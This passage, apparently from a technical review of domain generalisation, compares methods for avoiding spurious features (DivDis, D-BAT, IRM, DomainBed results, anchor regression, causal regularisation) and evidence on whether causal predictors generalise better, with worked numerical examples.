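| Digits paired with clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits paired with cars and trucks | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

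In the first two data sets, the digit always matches the other half of the image during training, but only the other half determines the label in the test. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, D-BAT did not beat ERM by more than the margin of error. These scores are for whichever of two models had the higher validation accuracy. When both features fit the training data perfectly, a validation set from the same distribution cannot distinguish the models, so choosing between them requires labelled images in which the features disagree.

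The method from *Predicting is not Understanding* penalises the squared cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, which describe how each model responds to small changes in the input. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. We can see what this does with the linear rules a·s + b·g and c·s + d·g, where s is shape and g is landscape. As before, both fit the training photographs if a + b = 1 and c + d = 1. Perpendicular gradients mean that ac + bd = 0, and it follows that

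(a − b)(c − d) = −1

For a cow on a beach, the two rules return a − b and c − d. These have opposite signs, so exactly one rule is right, even if both use more than one feature.

With real images, two models' gradients can also be perpendicular even though the models give the same answers on every photograph. This can happen when the gradients differ only in directions in which natural images never vary, such as changes to isolated pixels. The method therefore uses unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, and penalises gradients that point in other directions. Unlike the other two methods, it does not require specifying in advance which new images the models should disagree about, although images of the expected kind help.

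All three methods can miss features that are hard to learn. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digit was 99.4% accurate. The best head for the CIFAR photograph was 53.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and an upper bound of 68.7%. If the photograph were the causal feature, none of these heads would have been a good rule to choose.

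### How many labels and environments the choice takes

To choose among N candidates using randomly sampled labels, Lee and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best and second-best candidates and δ is the permitted probability of choosing wrongly. With two candidates, a gap of 30 percentage points and δ = 5%, this gives 98 labels. A hundred candidates would need only 185, but a gap of 5 points between two candidates would need about 3,500. Labelling the images on which the heads disagree can be far cheaper. On the digits paired with cars and trucks, one label was enough.

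These labels identify the best candidate in the environment they come from. If we want the candidate with the best average accuracy over future environments, each environment counts as one observation, however many images it contains. The same bound applies, because it requires only independent values between 0 and 1. For two candidates whose average accuracies differ by 30 points, it requires 98 environments instead of 98 labels. Fewer will often be enough, since this is a worst-case figure, but benchmark data sets usually have between three and six.

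### Leave-one-environment-out validation

Researchers who have only a few environments can use each of them for both training and validation. Leave-one-environment-out validation tests one group of training settings at a time, such as a learning rate and a penalty weight:

1. Train a model on all the environments except one, and measure its accuracy on that one.
2. Repeat this with each environment left out in turn, and average the accuracies.
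3. Keep the settings with the highest average, and train a final model with them on all the environments.

The procedure chooses settings, and the final model is a new one trained with them. Retraining with another seed can change which features a network uses, so the final model may behave differently in a new environment from the models tested.

In a structural conflict, the procedure can also choose the wrong rule by a wide margin. In the regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20, suppose we fit each regression in one environment and test it in the other. The average squared error is 0.96 for a regression on both inputs and 15 for a regression on the cause alone, so we would keep the spurious input.

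Choosing among many candidates using only a few environments can also favour one that was just lucky. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same long-run accuracy of 70%, and each candidate's accuracy varies between environments with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of the others. Averaged over three held-out environments, the best candidate will score about 89%, or about 81% if there are only 20 candidates. In a fresh environment, the expected accuracy of either winner is 70%. More images from the same three environments would not help, because the luck comes from which environments were held out. With 30 held-out environments, the best of the 1,000 would score about 76%.

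Some models are better at everything, so a test of whether success in one held-out environment carries over to another has to control for overall performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this for language models. It measures their accuracy at several points during fine-tuning, predicts each held-out score from the score on ordinary test data, and then correlates the residuals between held-out environments.

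Methods often rank differently on different benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation between Waterbirds and a third benchmark, NICO++, was negative, so methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++.

### DomainBed

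Many papers on domain generalisation report that their methods beat ERM, but they use different networks, data and rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. The first version covered nine methods and seven image data sets, including Colored MNIST and PACS. They held out one environment at a time for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

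They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 networks:

- **Training-environment validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pooled portion. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** assumes that training and test environments are draws from one population of environments.
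- **Oracle selection** picks the network with the highest accuracy on a validation set from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows how good the candidates were. They allowed only 20 looks at the validation set for each search, to limit how far the choice could fit the test environment.

The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all seven data sets, and then the accuracy on Colored MNIST. CORAL and MMD train the network to produce similar feature distributions in every environment. Group DRO here treats each environment as a group.

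| Method | Average, training-environment | Average, leave-one-out | Average, oracle | Colored MNIST, training-environment | Colored MNIST, leave-one-out | Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
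| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |

Under each of the three rules, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four data sets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied image distortions during training and careful tuning. They add that other methods might benefit from the same changes.

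Colored MNIST is the only one of the data sets with a known spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses. With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM on it by almost 12 points. The candidates therefore included good IRM networks, but neither of the other rules selected them. On the other six data sets, which have no such reversal, the IRM penalty lowered accuracy on average. Under oracle selection, IRM averages 69.0% on them and ERM 70.7%.

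The scores of about 52% on Colored MNIST are averages over three very different tests. When the test environment is one of the two with the usual colours, the training data include the reversed colours, and a network that learns shape can be right 75% of the time. When the test environment is the reversed one, both training environments reward relying on colour, and a network that does so is right only 10% of the time in the test. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is about 53%.

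Leave-one-environment-out validation did worse than training-environment validation for every method, and most of ERM's drop in performance came from Colored MNIST. With two training environments, leaving one out means training on one and testing on the other. If colour is linked to opposite labels in the two environments, a network that learns the first well fails on the second, so this validation method probably favours settings under which the network learns little.

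*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high accuracy on validation data from the training environments often did badly in the test environment. It attributes this to the spurious relation, which is also present in the validation data.

### WILDS and newer comparisons

The environments in the WILDS data sets come from real data collection. One of these data sets, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no labelled training data. Lee and colleagues report that DivDis reached 90.4% on Camelyon17 and the method in *Predicting is not Understanding* reached 82.5%. The best of five established methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7%. DivDis and D-BAT used unlabelled images from hospitals outside the training set, which DomainBed's rules do not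 allow, so their success doesn't contradict DomainBed's finding.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that, in medical data with artificial spurious relations, domain generalisation methods clearly beat ERM only when the relations were extremely strong. In that case, ERM did worse than chance after the relations flipped. The domain generalisation methods did better, but still much worse than ERM trained on data without the spurious relations.

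More recent experiments start from pretrained networks, and ERM is still hard to outperform. In 2026, Behnam and Wang compared methods on three DomainBed data sets, keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only what they added to it. ERM and IRM scored almost the same, with 62.2% each on PACS, 74.3% and 74.5% on VLCS, and 56.5% and 56.1% on Office-Home. Their own method scored roughly two to four points higher, but no independent team has yet reported the same gain.

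*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the idea to language models that detect malicious prompts, treating each source of prompts as an environment. For a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B, testing on a left-out data set revealed an 8.4-point gap. The paper tests seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the network's features that identify the data set. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the directions did worst, which suggests that the features that identify a data set also help to recognise malicious prompts. The tuning was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

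A held-out environment may not be new to a network that was pretrained on much of the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that such training data cover many styles of image and may include those used for testing. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also criticises DomainBed's protocol for using pretrained weights and for testing on only one environment at a time. If a network has already learned from millions of sketches, we can learn little about selection across environments from its high score on sketches.

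### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple explanation for ERM's strength. It compared many models' accuracy on data from the training distribution with their accuracy on shifted data. The two were strongly correlated across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training durations. This was true for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, but the correlation was weaker for Camelyon17 and some artificial corruptions. If this pattern is general, the best way to do well in a new environment is to do well in the training environments, which is what ERM is designed to do.

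In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a benchmark with this pattern doesn't test reliance on spurious features, because its test environment contains no shift that makes those features harmful.

A small example shows how much depends on the shift. Let the label Y be 1 or −1, equally often. Let shape be a feature with mean Y and landscape a feature with mean 2Y in training, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. A rule adds b times the landscape to the shape and predicts the sign of the total. If the landscape has mean mY in a new environment, the rule's accuracy there is

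Φ((1 + bm) / √(1 + b²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for four rules.

| Weight on landscape | Training (m = 2) | Weaker relation (m = 1) | No relation (m = 0) | Reversed relation (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 96.3 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

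If the relation only weakens, every rule that uses the landscape still beats the rule that ignores it. A benchmark with this shift would score ERM above a causal method because the causal method ignores the landscape, as it is meant to. If the relation disappears or reverses, the ranking is the opposite, and the rules with the highest training accuracy do worst.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it examines still show accuracy on the line. For future benchmarks, it recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change spurious relations in real data.

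Other work supports this reading. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that DomainBed's data sets, apart from Colored MNIST, were not designed around spurious correlations. In the satellite data from WILDS, label proportions differ between African and non-African regions. The test images are several years newer than the training images, but the test does not reverse the relation between region and label.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that adding one environment can make a hard test much easier. In Colored MNIST, several methods did much worse in the environment with reversed colours than in the others. This gap remained after adding another environment with the usual colours, but mostly disappeared after adding one in which the colours were also reversed, though less strongly. ERM can do well in a held-out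 environment just because some training environment resembles it.

Another weakness of the argument that ERM is enough is the choice of models to compare. If two networks in the example above give shape and landscape equal weight, but the second detects shape twice as strongly, the second is more accurate both in training (99.8% against 98.3%) and after the reversal (76.0% against 50.0%). Yet it would be right 97.7% of the time after the reversal if it ignored the landscape. Miller and colleagues varied architectures and amounts of training, which may mainly change how well a network detects features, not how it weights them.

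This example also limits the reply by Salaudeen and colleagues. If the models differ mostly in skill, accuracy can rise in both the training and held-out environments even when a benchmark contains a harmful reversal. A linear relationship between the two accuracies is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark unless the models also differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

Averages over a test set can also hide the problem. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on four fifths of the test images but lowers it from 70% to 50% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises to 74%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of test images on which accuracy on the line breaks down, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks.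 Such a search could find some groups by chance, but the groups they found were semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### When label noise breaks the pattern

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the label) can also make accuracy inside the training distribution negatively correlated with accuracy outside it. They prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers in a new environment.

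A model can memorise a mislabelled photograph the same way it memorises a photograph of a cow on sand, by putting weight on the photograph's accidental details. Those weights may do little harm while the details stay as they were in training, but they can push predictions far from the right answer if a new environment changes the details. Sanyal and colleagues add that a simple spurious feature can make this worse by overshadowing the more complex features that matter and leaving the model with more nuisance features.

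This makes a model's poor performance in a held-out environment harder to interpret, because the cause may be memorised noise rather than reliance on a spurious relation. If the cause is noise, cleaning the labels might help more than changing the training objective.

### Comparing feature use across environments

Accuracy in a new environment shows that a model has failed but not which feature is to blame. *From Training to Deployment* proposes a test for individual features of a model that someone has already trained. It requires at least three environments, and compares the others with a chosen reference environment. For each feature j, it has two steps:

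1. In each environment e, replace the feature's value with a random value from the reference environment, and measure the average absolute change in the model's output. Call this Cⱼ(e).
2. Divide the variance of Cⱼ(e) across environments by the square of its mean. The result is the normalised sensitivity ratio.

For example, a linear model might put weight w on a feature with variance 1 in every hospital. If the feature's mean is 0 in the reference hospital and 1 and 3 in two others, the average changes are about 1.40|w| and 3.02|w|, and the ratio is 0.13. If its mean is 0 in all three, both changes are about 1.13|w| and the ratio is zero. The paper proves that, in a linear model of the data, the ratio is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one. The proof assumes that causal features have the same distribution in every environment, that spurious features shift, and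 that they shift by unequal distances from the reference. If a spurious feature shifted by 1 and −1 from a reference of 0, its ratio would also be zero, although IRM and invariant causal prediction can detect such shifts.

The weight w cancels in the ratio, which the paper presents as an advantage because the test can detect a spurious feature even if its weight is small. But for the same reason, the ratio cannot be used to choose between two linear models. A model that relies almost entirely on shape and one that relies almost entirely on landscape get the same ratio for each feature. For linear models, the ratio measures whether a feature's distribution shifts between environments, and finding which model uses the shifting features less still requires comparing the weights.

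The theorem also covers an easier case than a structural conflict. Its spurious features depend on the causal features plus unrelated noise, so they add no information about the label once the causal features are known. With unlimited data, ERM would give them zero weight. In the regression example, the variance of X₁ changes with the environment, so the ratio could mark the true cause as spurious.

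The ratio separated causal from spurious features perfectly on synthetic data that met the conditions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts. On bicycle rental records grouped by month, it recovered six of the eight features that the paper counts as causal. The average temperature differed by 6 to 9 °C between those groups. By the theorem's logic, such a shift marks temperature as spurious, although warm weather plausibly makes people cycle more.

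## When causal predictors do and do not predict better

The case for causal predictors rests on the idea that a feature that causes the label will also predict it well in new environments. This idea combines three properties, and a feature can have any one of them without the other two:

- A feature is causal if it enters the mechanism that produces the label.
- It is stable if the best way to predict the label from it is the same in every environment.
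- It is useful if including it lowers the error in the environments where people will use the model.

Suppose half the population is at high risk of a disease and gets it 40% of the time, while the other half gets it 10% of the time. A preventive drug halves both rates. One hospital gives the drug to everyone at high risk and to no one else, so 20% of treated people and 10% of untreated people fall ill. Another hospital gives it at random, so 12.5% of treated people and 25% of untreated people fall ill. If nobody records who is at high risk, a model trained on the first hospital's data will predict more disease for people who take the drug, when in the second hospital they have less. The drug is therefore neither a stable nor a useful feature, even though it affects the disease.

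Suppose that doctors in the first hospital order a scan for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and doctors in the second order it for 60% and 20%. The scan order doesn't cause the disease, and its relation to the disease differs between the hospitals. But if ill and healthy patients are equally common, guessing "ill" when there is a scan order and "healthy" when there isn't is right 90% of the time in the first hospital and 70% in the second, so the scan order helps prediction in both.

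| Feature | Causal | Stable | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive drug, risk group unrecorded | Yes | No | No |
| Random digit in the patient's record number | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor's order for a scan | No | No | Yes |
| Rash that every ill person has and no one else has | No | Yes | Yes |

### Predicting a disease from its symptoms

If a disease causes a rash that perfectly predicts it, a model restricted to the causes of the disease would ignore the rash. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about symptoms in general.

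Most symptoms are less reliable. Suppose the rash still follows every case of the disease, but 5% of healthy people also have the rash. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 69% of those with the rash are ill. In a hospital where 1% have the disease, 17% of those with the rash are ill. Patients without the rash are healthy in both hospitals.

One can correct for the difference in disease rates if the new hospital's rate is known. The rash multiplies the odds of disease by 100/5 = 20 in every hospital, so only the starting odds need to change. The correction may be unnecessary if the model also uses the causes of the disease. If one hospital sees more cases because more of its patients smoke, the probability of disease given both smoking and the rash is the same in the two hospitals, because smoking affects the disease, and the disease affects the skin, in the same way in both.

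### When the other features can change without limit

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove the main theoretical result in favour of causal predictors. Suppose the label's conditional distribution given a set of features S is the same in every environment. Then the best prediction from S alone has the lowest worst-case squared error of any rule, including rules that use other features, over all environments that preserve this conditional distribution.

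When the noise in the label has a constant variance σ², the rule based on S has error σ² in every environment. Some of the permitted environments turn all the other features into pure noise, and in those no rule can have an error below σ². No rule therefore has a lower worst-case error than the one based on S.

The direct causes form such a set if no environment intervenes on the label, but the theorem holds for any set with the same property. If the rash is also stable, we can add it to S and get a lower guaranteed error, although the guarantee then covers fewer environments. We can't use the training data to test whether the property will hold in a future environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing substantial can be proved about unseen environments without some such assumption.

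Several sets of features can be stable at once, as the results on invariance tests showed. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) identify the best one for prediction, which they call the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes and is contained in the Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes every other feature redundant. They prove that regressing on the stable blanket gives the lowest squared error among regressions that generalise to new environments.

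For example, suppose a label equals its cause plus noise of variance 1, and each of its two effects equals the label plus noise of variance 1. One effect is stable across environments and the other isn't. Predicting from the cause alone gives an error of 1. Predicting from the cause and the stable effect, which together are the stable blanket here, gives 0.5. Using all three features gives 0.33 in training, but that error isn't guaranteed in other environments.

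### When shifts are bounded

Unlimited changes are rare in practice, and with a limit on them the best predictor can use unstable features again. Take X₁ → Y → X₂ once more, with X₁ and the noise in Y both of variance 1, and

X₂ = cY + noise with variance 1

where c varies between environments. A rule aX₁ + bX₂ then has the risk

(1 − a − bc)² + (1 − bc)² + b²

The table gives the rule with the lowest worst-case risk for several ranges of c.

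| Possible values of c | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| −1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the best rule is the ordinary regression for the lowest value of c. X₂ is still worth using when its relation to the label varies by a factor of four, as in the second row. The causal rule is best once the range of c includes zero, because X₂ may then contain no information about the label. It is also best if the noise in X₂ can grow without limit.

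If we care about average error instead, a relation that sometimes reverses can still be worth using. Suppose c is normally distributed across environments with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is negative in about 16% of them. The rule 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂ has an average risk of 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal rule, although its risk is 1.875 when c = −1.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also prove that the causal rule does at least as well on average as a regression on the pooled training data if c has mean zero, and also for other means if c varies enough. But the regression in this comparison is fitted to a fixed set of training environments. With enough environments drawn from the same population, pooled regression would do at least as well as the causal rule.

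### Anchor regression

A user who expects moderate shifts may want a compromise between ordinary regression and the causal rule. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a method with one setting, γ, for the size of shift to guard against. It requires an anchor, a variable that affects the others but that none of them affects, such as a label for the environment. Let r be the prediction error and r_A its average for a given value of the anchor. Anchor regression minimises

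E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²]

When the anchor is an environment label, the first term measures the scatter of the errors within environments, and the second measures how far each environment's average error is from zero. With γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalises rules that predict systematically too high in one environment and too low in another.

For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training, up to about √γ times their typical size. Their example has a hidden cause H and an anchor A that is 1 or −1:

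X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal weight is 1. Ordinary regression gives X a weight of 5/3 because X also carries information about H. In general, anchor regression gives X a weight of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the squared error when a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift.

| Rule | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
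|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal weight predicts better than ordinary regression only for shifts larger than 2, and better than anchor regression with γ = 5 only for shifts larger than about 3.5.

If the hidden cause H shifts by t instead, the error of a rule with weight b rises by (3 − b)²t², which is 4t² for the causal weight and only about 1.8t² for ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which predicting with the causal effect did worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every size of shift. If the anchor also acts on H in training, and reaches X only through H, raising γ moves the weight towards 3, further from the causal effect. Anchor regression is therefore stable under the kinds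 of shift seen in training. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that anchor regression approaches the causal effect as γ grows if the instrumental-variable assumptions hold, which require the anchor to affect the label only through the inputs.

Researchers also have to observe the anchor. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends the method to cases where they have only noisy measurements of it.

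### Causal regularisation

Anchor regression responds to differences in averages, so it can't detect environments that differ only in their variances. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use the average squares and products of the variables instead, and they need only two environments and no causal model. They first find the weights β* at which a small change in any weight would change the risk by the same amount in both environments. They then minimise

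½(R₁ + R₂) + (γ/2)·D

where R₁ and R₂ are the two risks and D measures the distance from β*, giving more importance to directions in which the inputs differ more between the environments. They prove that this sum is the worst-case risk over a class of environments that grows with γ.

We can try this on environments A and D from the discussion of invariance tests, where the variance of X₁ and the noise in X₂ both change but the noise in the label doesn't. The weight on X₂ is 1/(3 + γ). It equals one third for the pooled regression (γ = 0) and shrinks towards zero as γ grows, so the limit is the causal rule.

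In the earlier regression example, where the label noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, β* puts a weight of 0 on X₁ and 1 on X₂. A larger γ therefore moves the rule away from the cause and towards the equal-risk rule, which did worst when the relation between Y and X₂ reversed. This fits the theory, because Berarducci and colleagues treat robustness and causality as separate goals. Their limit has a causal interpretation only under further conditions, one of which fails here because the label noise differs between environments.

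### Sixteen tests on tabular data

We need data to find out how large real shifts are and how many causes go unrecorded. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal features on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables of named variables, such as age and education, so the researchers could look up what is known about the causes of each label. Each data set came divided into training and test environments.

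They sorted the features of each task by their relation to the label:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the label and features where causation may run both ways.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label.

In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are racial groups. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status count as causal. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain, so obesity is only arguably causal. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table gives the number of features for some of the tasks.

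| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned each kind on data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training environments, up to the margin of error. Models with only the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

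Using only the causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy when models moved to a new environment, except in one task. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller for models with all the features. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where the models with causal features predicted the most common label for everyone.

In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models using only those features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new environments. Surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks.

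Automated searches for invariance did not help. On the eight tasks with enough training environments for IRM, REx and similar methods, none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks on which Nastl and Hardt ran it.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each task. Hardly any of these subsets beat the full set, except in the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new environment, even though the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. They do not explain this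 result, but perhaps some skills are harder for pupils in some environments than in others.

### Objections about unmeasured causes and the size of the shifts

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory and its assumptions probably fail in data like these. One assumption is that the features include all the direct causes of the label. Five variables out of 7,491 can hardly be all the causes of death in hospital, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict definition may leave some out. The arguably causal sets should miss fewer causes, but no data set records everything that affects a person's income or health. If an unrecorded cause varies between environments, the relation between the label and the recorded causes can vary too, as it did with the preventive drug.

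Machlanski and colleagues find signs of this in Nastl and Hardt's results. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models (income, public health coverage and voting), many of the features classed as causal had the largest changes in their relation to the label. These included place of birth and race in the income data. For many non-causal features, the relation changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unmeasured variables disturb the relation. Either would help explain why a model with access to stable non-causal features did better.

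This explains the result well, but it does little to support the practical advice to use causal features. If careful researchers who consult the literature cannot pick out causes with a stable relation to the label, other users probably can't either. Nastl and Hardt add that causal effects themselves vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

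Another objection is that the shifts were too small. Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1

where x is the feature they call causal, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 in the test, the model with all the features predicts better. If s is −1, the model with x alone does. Suppose b·r has variance B and is independent of x. The errors of the full model are then 1 and 1 + 4B in the two tests, while the error of the model with x alone is 1 + B in both. As the equation is written, however, r helps to produce y, so it is a cause whose effect reverses. The simulation therefore supports stable features over unstable ones, whichever of them are causal.

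In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features do best only when the shift is strong. The objection resembles the one about image benchmarks, that avoiding spurious features can't improve a model's score on a test without a harmful reversal. But Nastl and Hardt's environments are ones that people might really encounter, such as different population groups, so weak shifts are part of the finding. They suggest that causal methods may help more in predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and in predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system.

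Machlanski and colleagues also point out that a cause may be badly measured. If Y is X₁ plus noise, both with variance 1, knowing X₁ exactly cuts the squared error in predicting Y from 2 to 1. If X₁ is recorded with measurement error of variance 9, the recorded value cuts the error only to 1.9, and a well-measured effect of Y would be far more useful.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the features may work. If the environments are reweightings of one another, and every case is possible in all of them, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features, because the probability of each label given all the features is then the same in every environment. Weights that also depend on the label can change that probability, as the different disease rates did in the rash example.

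The later evidence is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's but not independent of it. A revised version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which presents a method for learning classifiers from causal features, reuses their environments and lists of causes, so it does not check whether the lists are right. It describes its results as in line with earlier evidence that a model restricted to causes predicts less accurately.

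### Using unstable features only where they help

When a feature helps prediction in some environments and harms it in others, unlabelled data from a new environment may be enough to tell whether to use it there. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) use a predictor based on stable features to assign provisional labels in the new environment, then learn from these how the unstable features relate to the label there.

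Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and an animal's shape identifies it correctly 80% of the time in every country. The landscape is right 90% of the time in one country and 10% in another, and mistakes about shape are unrelated to the landscape. The two features then agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the photographs in the first country and 26% in the second. A learner can compute these rates without true labels and use them to decide whether to follow the landscape or reverse it. Following it in the first country and reversing it in the second gives 90% accuracy in both, compared with 80% for shape alone. If both features tend to be wrong on the same photographs, the agreement rate is misleading.

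*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* deals with proxies for causes that nobody recorded. Its main example has a hidden cause C₁ and a recorded cause C₂, with

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

where every variable on the right has variance 1. X doesn't affect Y, but it carries information about C₁. A regression on C₂ alone has an error of 2, and one on C₂ and X has an error of 1.5. If the mean of C₁ moves by δ, the errors become 2 + δ² and 1.5 + 0.25δ², so the proxy becomes more valuable. If X receives extra noise of variance w, the errors are 2 and 1.5 + 0.25w, so it is better to drop the proxy once w exceeds 2.

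Extra noise in X also raises its variance, which one can measure without labels. The method uses changes like this to choose which features to predict from. It fits a regression on the pooled data for each subset of the features, then learns from the training environments which subset has the lowest error for a given pattern of variances and correlations. In a new environment, it computes the pattern and either selects one subset or averages the predictions from several.

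This can fail because different changes can produce the same distribution of features. Adding noise of variance 10 to C₁ gives the recorded features exactly the same distribution as adding it to X. The regression that uses the proxy has an error of 4 in both cases, but the regression on C₂ alone has an error of 12 when the noise is in C₁ and 2 when it is in X. No method that uses only unlabelled features can choose the better regression in both cases, so one needs to know which kind of change is likely.

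*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* tests the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and four weather variables as features. The table gives the mean squared error on days left out of training.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |
| Choosing features for each day | 33.78 |
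| Adjusting every weight for each day | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction identified no causes, so it predicted the average. For anchor regression, the selected γ was 1 every time, which makes it ordinary regression. Choosing the features for each day helped a little, but letting every weight depend on the day's weather pattern helped more.

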